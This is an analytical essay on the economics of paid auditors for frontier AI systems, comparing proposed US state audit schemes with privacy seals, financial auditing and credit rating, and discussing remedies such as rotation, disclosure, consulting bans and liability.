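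The best-known test of this idea concerns privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe, an American organisation, sold them for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the TRUSTe seal among roughly half a million of the most popular sites. He judged their behaviour using data from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

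By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one. Most certified sites were fine, but the seal gave visitors more reason to worry about a site. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site. It was smaller but still statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, which have more ways to fail the tests.

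One reason is that the seal covered less than visitors probably assumed. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it used personal information but did not limit how much email the site sent or forbid it from distributing spyware. An honest auditor could therefore have certified some of these sites. Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In January 2006 its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and to disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

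TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Even if both statements are true, they don't refute Edelman, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still certify sites that are worse, as a group, than those that never applied.

Websites kept buying the seal because customers responded to it. Edelman cites research on shopping comparison sites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. TRUSTe's early members were respectable companies, and he suggests that people were slow to learn that this had changed, so later members could benefit from the early ones' reputation. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. This is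 only rough evidence of decline, since he had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, had stricter entry rules, such as requiring a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy, although with so few cases the better result could be chance. But BBBOnLine took a long time to approve applicants and had issued only 631 certificates. Customers did not reward the stricter seal enough to keep it going, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined.

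Companies that buy AI should be harder to fool than people browsing the web in 2006, especially if they employ staff who can read an audit report. But someone has to be able to check whether certified products are safer. Edelman could check this for websites because TRUSTe published a list of its members. California's IVOs will not have to tell the state which systems they assessed. Ohio's bill would make each IVO list every model it had verified in a yearly report, and the state would publish a redacted version. If that version included the models' names, a researcher with a record of AI incidents could repeat Edelman's comparison.

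## What happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor?

An auditor wants repeat business, and a client that fails an audit has a reason to hire a different auditor next time. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, treats this as a key design flaw in the American IVO schemes. The damage depends on how much an auditor could lose by being honest and what consequences it would face for dishonesty.

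### The honesty condition

Suppose an auditor has found that a system fails. It can report the failure or write a false pass. Four quantities matter:

- *R* is the value to the auditor of keeping the client.
- *q* is the chance that an honest failing report loses the client.
- *L* is what the auditor loses if someone exposes a false pass.
- *p* is the chance of that exposure.

On average, reporting a failure honestly costs the auditor *q* × *R*, and a false pass costs it *p* × *L*. An auditor that cares only about money will report the failure if *p* × *L* is at least *q* × *R*. The earlier rule for licensed auditors, that *p* must exceed 1/*n*, is the special case in which an honest report always loses the client, *R* is one fee, and *L* is the fees of all *n* clients.

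In a hypothetical example, a client is worth $10 million to its auditor, an honest failing report has a 50 percent chance of losing that client, and a false pass has a 5 percent chance of being exposed. Honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average, so it must stand to lose at least $100 million from exposure to be deterred from giving a false pass. If the chance of exposure rises to 25 percent, a loss of $20 million is enough. If a public body assigns auditors at random, as researchers did in a trial with environmental auditors in India, the client can no longer dismiss its auditor. The chance of losing the client over an honest report then falls close to zero, so even a small penalty is enough to deter a false pass.

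The condition leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest even when they would earn more by being dishonest. It also leaves out shared error, where the auditor and the client both trust a test that does not work. It is also easy to overlook consulting work for the same client, which can be worth more than the audit.

Leniency is also usually subtler than changing a fail to a pass. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests only within it and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules for her competitors, but the problem she describes is real. Such a report is much harder to expose than a false pass because everything in it can be true.

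### Why a large auditor may be safer

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. DeAngelo argued there and in another 1981 paper that larger audit firms have better reasons to report problems. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explained and criticised her reasoning.

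DeAngelo assumes that an auditor learns about a client during the first audit, which makes later audits cheaper. Competing firms know this when they bid, so they offer to do the first audit at a loss and expect to recover the money later. Suppose the first audit of a developer costs $10 million, including a normal profit, and each later one costs $5 million. Over a five-year relationship, competition pushes the fee down to $6 million a year. The auditor loses $4 million in the first year and earns it back at $1 million a year. If the developer leaves after one audit, the auditor never recovers the $4 million, which is *R* in this example. *R* excludes the other $20 million of the $24 million in future fees, because that money pays for the later audits.

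A firm with many such clients risks losing the future profits from all of them if it cheats for one and the others find out. DeAngelo's theory treats these profits as a kind of bond that the firm forfeits if it misbehaves. *L* grows with every client the firm adds, while *R* for any one client stays the same.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditing costs fall in this way. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a problem very vague. This second objection matters a great deal for AI, because a global accounting network has plenty to lose, which is a reason to report the failures it finds, but it may not know how to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Getting bigger doesn't always help either. *The Audit Quality Effects of Small Audit Firm Mergers in the United States* (Christensen, Smith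 and colleagues, 2023) found that quality fell after small audit firms merged, judging by their fees and the deficiencies that the American audit regulator identified.

Large firms also consist of smaller offices, each with its own clients to keep. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined 6,747 American companies that the largest accounting firms audited in the 1996 financial year. Each firm's largest client accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the combined sales of all the companies the firm audited. Within the local office that signed the report, the average client accounted for about 8 percent. A partner there could lose staff and pay if a big client left, even if the loss hardly affected the firm as a whole.

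Yet Reynolds and Francis found no sign that these offices were softer on their big clients. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors were *more* likely to issue a formal warning about a company's survival if it was a large client of the office. They reason that a failed audit of a large, well-known company does more harm to the auditor's reputation and leads to bigger lawsuits. A big client therefore raises *L* as well as *R*. The finding is reassuring, but the audit firms studied had thousands of clients and faced a real danger of being sued, and the Enron scandal destroyed one of them a few years later.

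### Shopping for a pass

A company that can ask several auditors and publish only the answer it likes may get a passing result for a model that should fail, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an independent 20 percent chance of passing such a model by mistake. A company that quietly asks five auditors will get at least one pass 67 percent of the time. If a better test cuts each auditor's chance of error to 2 percent, the company will get at least one pass about 10 percent of the time.

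Economists have studied this problem in credit rating, where agencies judge how likely a bond is to default and the company issuing the bond usually pays. In 2009, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled a market in which every agency truthfully reports what it believes. Less precise ratings lead to more shopping for a favourable one in their model, according to the summary in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). By the same logic, shopping is a bigger danger for tests of rare and poorly understood abilities than for tests of a hiring tool that an auditor can run on 20,000 applications.

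Bolton and colleagues built a model in which agencies can also lie. An agency sets a fee, gets imperfect private information about an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer then decides whether to buy the rating and publish it. Nobody buys a bad rating, so an agency that proposes one earns nothing. Some investors understand this arrangement, and others take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

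In this model an agency tells the truth only if its fee is smaller than the expected damage to its reputation. This is the honesty condition with *q* equal to 1 and *R* equal to the fee. Bolton and colleagues admit that it is rather extreme to assume that investors can always recognise a lie after a default. If they sometimes miss one, *p* is lower and lying is profitable in more cases.

The model predicts that rating agencies will inflate ratings most for important clients and during booms, when defaults are rare and more investors trust the ratings. An AI boom could have the same effect on auditors if customers are rushing to buy and few certified systems have failed yet.

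### When competition helps

In this model, two truthful agencies do less good than one. If there is only one agency and it proposes a bad rating, the issuer can hide it only by going unrated. If there are two and they disagree, the issuer can publish the good rating and hide the bad one, and trusting investors buy too much. Competition reduces both the fee an agency can earn by lying and the future profits it would lose. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, these effects cancelled out, leaving only the harm from shopping for ratings. Competition is better in one case, when the choice is between two truthful agencies and one that lies.

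The same economists had earlier studied banks that recommend their own products to customers, and found that competition did reduce overselling there, because each bank needed to set its products apart. The results may differ because a bank has to win over the customer who will act on its advice, while a rating agency has to win over the issuer, whose interests differ from those of the investors who rely on the rating.

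Sometimes a company wants a strict auditor because its customers or investors do. Simunic and Stein discuss companies that replace a satisfactory local accountant with a well-known national firm when they first sell shares to the public. They argue that investors pay less for shares in a company whose accounts they distrust, so managers gain from hiring a firm whose name investors trust. Competition among auditors should therefore raise audit quality where customers and investors can tell strict auditors from lax ones, and lower it where they can't or where the law gives every certificate the same effect.

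Some of Hadfield and Clark's proposals for keeping private regulators competitive also make honesty harder to sustain. They want companies to be able to switch regulators fairly easily, which raises *q*. They also suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market, which reduces *L* because the regulator has fewer other clients to lose. To keep regulators honest, the government then has to detect more of the false passes.

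### A handful of clients

Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard whose rule of thumb was that no client should provide more than 15 percent of an audit office's fees. If one firm audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, charged them equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide 16.7 percent of its income, which is over the limit. If three firms each audited two of them, each client would provide half of its auditor's income. A firm would need about $67 million a year in total fees to accept a $10 million contract from a frontier developer and stay within the guideline.

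A firm with two or three clants has little to lose, so it will stay honest only if *p* is high. With the figures from the first example, an accounting network with $1 billion of other business to lose would need a *p* of only 0.5 percent. But that assumes its other clients would leave, and a supermarket chain may not care that the firm auditing its accounts also passed a dangerous AI model.

A shortage of auditors has the opposite effect. If only two firms are competent to audit a frontier model, a developer that dismisses one has a single alternative, so its threat to leave is weaker. Dropping an auditor right after a bad report would also attract attention from journalists and officials. *q* could therefore be lower for frontier AI than for ordinary software, at least until more audit firms enter the market.

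Developers also have power over auditors because they control access to the models. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described the dilemma this creates in a post on the forum LessWrong. If an assessor marks a developer down for withholding information, the developer has a reason to be more open, but it can also dismiss the assessor as ignorant. If the assessor makes its best guess instead, a developer that is doing worse than the assessor would guess gains by keeping quiet. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers from the outside, ran into the first problem. It initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

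Buck says that Redwood could manage without official relationships with developers, so a threat to end them would have little force. An organisation that needs access for its own research is more vulnerable to such a threat. In Illinois, the auditor will have a legal right to the materials it reasonably needs, but only while it is the auditor. If it lost the client, it could lose both the fee and the chance to study the client's models, which makes *R* larger than the value of the contract.

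Secrecy also keeps *p* low. Buck points out that assessors often examine confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. An outsider reading "based on private facts, things look ok" cannot tell a careful judgement from a generous one. Illinois officials receive only a redacted copy of each audit report, so they may have little chance of spotting a false pass. A lawsuit after an accident could still expose one, because developers must keep the full report. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for another five years.

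### Can the licence prevent a race to the bottom?

Hadfield and Clark reply that the government can check results, which raises *p*, and revoke the licences of lenient regulators, which raises *L*. They suggest that officials examine random samples of transactions at the banks a private regulator oversees to see how much money laundering it has missed. For drones, officials could try to break into the software themselves. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to watch one another, because one that loses clients to a rival that cheats has a reason to expose it.

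The reply assumes that the government can recognise a bad result, will pay to look for one, and will punish a regulator that large companies like. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulation is "only as good as the capacity and willingness of governments to regulate". They note that before the 2008 financial crisis, American credit rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. They also point out that before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the checks it had delegated, a problem government inspectors had repeatedly reported. Hadfield and Clark add that each government might leave oversight to other countries, so that too little is done overall.

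The draft Great American AI Act would avoid only part of the first mistake, because it adds formal oversight but keeps a broad shield against lawsuits. Rival auditors are also less likely to help in frontier AI than in banking, because they cannot see the evidence behind a suspicious pass unless the developer hires them next.

### Remedies that leave the choice with the company

*Bans on result-based fees* remove the most direct reward for passing a system. Suppose the auditor in the first example would also receive a $2 million bonus for a pass. Honesty would then cost it $7 million instead of $5 million, and *L* would have to be $140 million instead of $100 million. The bans in Illinois and California rule out the bonus but do not affect the other $5 million, which the auditor hopes to earn by being hired again.

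In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. Bolton and colleagues found that upfront fees would end inflated ratings in their model, though they noted that repeated dealings with the same issuer could bring back the pressure to inflate. Upfront fees would not stop issuers from shopping for a better rating. They also give an agency less reason to work hard, because it gets the same fee whatever it does, so someone would have to check its methods.

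*Bans on consulting* reduce *R*. If the auditor in the example also expected $15 million of profit from advising the client, *R* would be $25 million and *L* would have to be $250 million. A ban also prevents firms from auditing safeguards that they helped to design. The Illinois ban on financial ties exempts only payment for the audit, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill. The ban would therefore seem to prohibit a large consulting contract. The White House accord has no comparable rule. Desai notes that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, so a developer could hire the firm that built its controls and still keep its promise.

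*Rotation* forces the company to change auditors after a fixed term. An auditor in its last year has no future audits to protect, so *R* falls close to zero, unless the auditor hopes to be rehired later or to sell the client something else. But each new auditor has to learn about the company. With the costs used to illustrate DeAngelo's theory, changing auditors every two years instead of every five raises the average annual cost from $6 million to $7.5 million, and a new auditor may miss problems that an experienced one would find. Rotation works better if the company also cannot dismiss the auditor early, because then an honest report cannot shorten the relationship. But if only two or three firms are competent, each would expect its old clients to return after a few years.

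*Disclosure* mainly discourages shopping for a lenient auditor. If a company has to publish every audit it commissions, asking five auditors no longer helps it. In Bolton and colleagues' model, combining this rule with payment up front produces the best result that the agencies' information allows. Publishing the reason for each change of auditor would also lower *q*, by making it embarrassing to dismiss a strict auditor. But a company can still sound out auditors informally before it commissions anything. For example, a developer in Illinois could use the practice audits that Levi and colleagues recommend to try two firms in 2027, then hire the more accommodating one in 2028.

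Bolton and colleagues also consider requiring every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies. The issuer can then neither hide a bad rating nor threaten to take its business elsewhere, so *q* is zero. For frontier AI, this would double the cost of auditing, but the total might be affordable because there are so few developers. It would also end most of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better methods, and the two auditors could still miss the same problems.

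*Auditor liability* raises both *L* and *p*, because lawyers for injured people can demand documents that no regulator has asked to see. American rating agencies long avoided most of this pressure. They won most of the cases against them by arguing that their ratings were free speech and came with extensive disclaimers, according to research that Bolton and colleagues cite. Even without such a defence, auditors, like developers, cannot lose more than they have. An audit firm worth $20 million that wrongly passes a system responsible for $1 billion of harm loses at most $20 million, so in the first example *p* would still have to be 25 percent. Insurance would let victims recover more, but it would also reduce the auditor's own loss unless the insurer charged careless firms more. And if wrongly passing a system could bankrupt an auditor, while wrongly failing one would lose it only one client,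 it may fail safe systems.

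## What does the record of financial auditing and credit rating show?

Accountants and credit rating agencies have long collected fees from the companies they judge, and some have failed badly. Because the rules changed at different times for different firms, researchers can compare auditors with and without public inspection, and ratings before and after bond issuers began to pay for them.

### What an audit promises

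A company's managers prepare its accounts. An auditor checks the accounts against accounting rules and gives an opinion on whether they are free of *material misstatement*, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decisions. The auditor offers "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not a guarantee. For example, if a retailer makes 50 million sales a year, its auditor tests only a sample of them. The auditor also looks at *internal controls*, the company's own procedures for preventing mistakes, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment.

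A company can lose money every year and still get a clean opinion, provided its accounts show the losses. The opinion does not mean that the company is well run or its shares worth buying. But the auditor must issue a *going-concern* warning if there is substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. At larger American listed companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on internal controls. That opinion is adverse if the auditor finds a *material weakness*, a gap in the controls that could let a material misstatement through.

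### Enron and Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Early in 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. An Andersen technical expert had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from his role advising on it.

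Late that year Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen employees had destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had given up auditing and almost all its 28,000 American employees had left. Andersen had little money left to pay investors, and most of the roughly $7.2 billion they recovered came from banks that had done business with Enron.

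DeAngelo's theory implies that Andersen should have been a safe auditor. Enron's fees were about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen stood to lose far more from a scandal than it could earn from Enron. But the partners who worked with Enron daily were in Houston, where Enron was an enormous client. Reynolds and Francis found no sign in 1996 data that local offices were, on average, more lenient with their big clients, but Andersen shows that an exception can do great damage.

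### What Congress changed

Before Enron, the big American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and published a clean report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced these reviews with inspections by a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the board, a private non-profit funded mainly by a compulsory fee on listed companies.

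A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or revoke their registration. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The law also requires it to publish a report on each inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes this duty as unique among American regulators that carry out inspections.

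The audited company still pays its auditor, but the Act gave managers less control over the auditor. A committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor. The auditor may not also sell the company bookkeeping, financial software design, internal auditing or several other services. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years.

Each of these changes affects one of the quantities in the honesty condition. The limits on consulting reduce *R*, the value of keeping the client. The independent committee reduces *q*, the chance that an honest report loses the client. Inspections raise *p*, the chance of exposure, and the board's penalties raise *L*, the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false pass. Illinois has copied part of the first change by banning financial ties between AI developers and their auditors, but it has no body to inspect the auditors' work.

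### Did inspection improve audits?

It is hard to tell whether inspection improves audits, mainly because the board inspects every firm that audits American listed companies, which leaves no uninspected group for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found such a group abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need an audit, but some governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries.

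Lamoreaux compared auditors open to inspection with auditors that inspectors could not examine. Those open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began. The later difference appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect auditing, but the groups' similarity before inspections makes that a less likely explanation.

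DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, looked instead at what the inspectors found. According to their 2015 working paper, they studied 13,933 opinions on internal controls for the financial years 2010 to 2013, about 85 percent of them from the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). For each audit firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had criticised the work on internal controls. They then checked whether the firm became stricter after the inspection report came out, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for trends that affected all of them.

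Firms that received heavier criticism became stricter. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0 percent after one of the mildest inspection reports (the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent after one of the harshest (the 90th). DeFond and Lennox found that the extra adverse opinions tended to go to companies whose accounts later proved wrong, so auditors do not appear to have been failing more clients indiscriminately. Audit fees also rose at the firms the board inspects every year, which suggests those firms were doing more work.

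In the same data, Big Four auditors gave an adverse opinion on controls to only 3.8 percent of the clients that later had to correct their 2010 accounts. For 2013 accounts, the figure was 9.0 percent. DeFond and Lennox reason that a company can only misstate its accounts materially if its controls have a material weakness. If so, all of these clients deserved an adverse opinion, and the auditors still gave 91 percent of them a clean one in 2013.

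Other studies mostly support the view that inspections help. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used differences in when inspections reached companies' auditors. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, as they should if investors trusted the figures more. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, found that when the board inspected a foreign auditor, financial reporting also improved at the auditor's other clients, which American rules do not cover. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) found that small and midsize audit firms made more rigorous decisions if the board inspected them every year instead of every three years.

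Other evidence suggests that inspections have limited effects. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors dismissed many of the inspectors' findings as differences of professional judgement. Another study they cite found that American audit firms lost little business after a bad inspection report, so the reports do little to steer clients towards better auditors. A third study found no significant link between inspectors' criticism of going-concern work and the warnings that firms issued afterwards, though inspectors rarely made that criticism.

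Inspections also reveal less when auditors can predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that audit teams can often guess which audits their own firm will inspect, and concentrate their effort on those. Their effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one they work harder on the same client's later audits. A government that inspects AI auditors would therefore learn more from surprise visits, and should not wait long to reinspect a firm just because it did well once.

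### How often inspectors find fault

The PCAOB's headline measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency". In its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), this means the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. At one consumer-goods company, for example, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices some business units used to record sales.

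An auditor's work can be deficient even when the company's accounts are right. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's own books. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. The Center speaks for the audit profession, and the figure seems to cover only the six largest firms.

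In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found serious deficiencies in 23 percent of the audits, down from 38 percent in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). For the Big Four, which audit companies worth about 80 percent of the American stock market, the rate fell from 20 to 8 percent over the same period. It had been 12 percent in 2020 and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023 (Thomson Reuters, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*).

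Size alone does not explain which firms do well. Deloitte and EY each had a deficiency rate of 5 percent in 2025, while Grant Thornton and BDO, the next two firms by size, had rates of 33 and 34 percent, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). American firms that have 100 or fewer listed clients and are outside the global networks had a rate of 32 percent, about the same as Grant Thornton and BDO, which are much larger.

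None of these rates is an estimate for all audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected, inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48. The 12 random audits had no deficiencies, but a firm with deficiencies in 20 percent of its audits would still have about a 7 percent chance of that result.

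The sudden improvement at the Big Four has also attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's essay puts the odds of such an improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calls it implausible that all four firms improved so much at once. The four reports for 2024 carried the same date, but those for 2025 were dated up to nine weeks apart. The essay suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but describes this as speculation. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* quotes a statement in which EY credits its own reforms for the improvement.

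The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the drop could still reflect better auditing, gentler inspection or a different choice of audits. Rates also fell sharply at small American firms, so special treatment for the Big Four could explain only part of the change. But the rate at foreign members of the global networks rose from 24 to 26 percent. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reported that a survey by an international group of audit regulators also found slightly more problems in 2025 than in 2024. In October the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still trying to identify what had caused the American results.

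### A public overseer can weaken

The board keeps its legal powers, but in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it. The Senate removed that provision. The SEC appoints the board's members and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can remove them at will. It has replaced all but one of them since President Trump returned to office. Logothetis is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. That experience is useful for the job, but it also gives outsiders a reason to ask how the board handles findings about EY.

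The SEC cut the 2026 budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million (Ho, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). Under its new strategy, the board will concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, so auditors who skip tests may have less to fear if no such damage results.

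The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it was planning to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026)). Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, which he says could let inspectors cover more audits (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). Using those assessments could also make it easier for the firms to predict which audits will be inspected.

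The studies of inspection mostly cover a period when the board was growing or well established. They are evidence that serious public inspection works, but not that a government will keep it serious. An AI regulator would face the same risk, and the companies pressing it to relax its inspections would be fewer and more powerful.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than €24 billion at its peak. In June 2020 it admitted that the €1.9 billion it supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. EY blamed an elaborate fraud.

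Germany had a public body that oversaw auditors throughout those three years. Early in 2019, journalists at the *Financial Times* published detailed allegations about Wirecard. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists.

In 2023 the audit overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest in Germany. The fine was tiny compared with the investors' losses, but EY had also lost several large German clients. Wirecard is only one case, so it cannot show how often public oversight fails. But oversight did not ensure that a leading firm carried out one of the simplest checks in auditing.

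### When the issuer pays for a rating

A credit rating is a forecast, and triple-A is the safest grade. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared ratings by Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, but S&P did not switch until 1974. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than those from Moody's. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

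The comparison with Moody's accounts for changes in the economy, since these would have affected both agencies. It does not establish whose ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. A general correction for harshness would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too, so the fees are the more convincing explanation.

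Evidence on competition is less settled. Fitch, long a distant third in the market, grew quickly from the late 1990s, and faster in some industries than in others. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share in an industry, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely matched to the interest rates that investors demanded. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that the link with higher ratings disappeared once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries that would have had high ratings anyway. The theory of rating shopping gives reasons to worry about competition, but the evidence from Fitch's growth does not prove that the worry is justified.

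The worst failure involved mortgages. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the pool to investors. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted. The safety of the top slice therefore depended on how likely the loans were to default together.

Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose house prices collapse one year in ten. The chance of default is 32 percent in a bad year and 2 percent in a good one, so the average is still 5 percent, but the top slice now loses money about one year in ten. An agency could estimate the average correctly and still greatly underestimate the risk to the top slice, especially if its data came from years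 when house prices were rising.

The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received the top grade that year, 83 percent were later downgraded. Moody's revenue from rating such complex products had grown from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, so it had a financial incentive not to look too closely for faults in its methods.

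Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tried to separate honest error from generosity. They studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are pools built largely from slices of other pools or from other debts, and compared the size of each one's top-rated slice with the size that a leading agency's own model supported. The models were bad, but the agency also departed from them in the issuers' favour, often allowing a larger slice. It made the most generous adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

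In 2010 Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier to sue and punish rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found that agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards, with no improvement in accuracy. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other effects of the financial crisis, but the result is consistent with the worry that an auditor facing heavy liability will protect itself by failing AI systems that are safe.

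### How far does this carry over to AI?

Whether financial auditing or credit rating is the closer precedent depends on what the AI auditor has to decide. In the Illinois compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would over a past period, much as in a financial audit. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the auditor would judge whether a model's future catastrophic risk is acceptable. That is a forecast, like a credit rating, and frontier AI has several of the features that made mortgage ratings go wrong. The product is new, its short history may be misleading, and a few large customers pay for the judgements. Thousands of copies of the same model can also share a flaw and fail together.

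Financial auditing has three supports that most AI auditing lacks. The first is settled rules. Accounting standards set when a company may count a sale as income, so two auditors who disagree are at least applying the same rule. Illinois lets each frontier developer write its own framework, which is a bit like letting each company write its own accounting standards. Auditing a hiring tool against an 80 percent rule is much closer to auditing a company's accounts.

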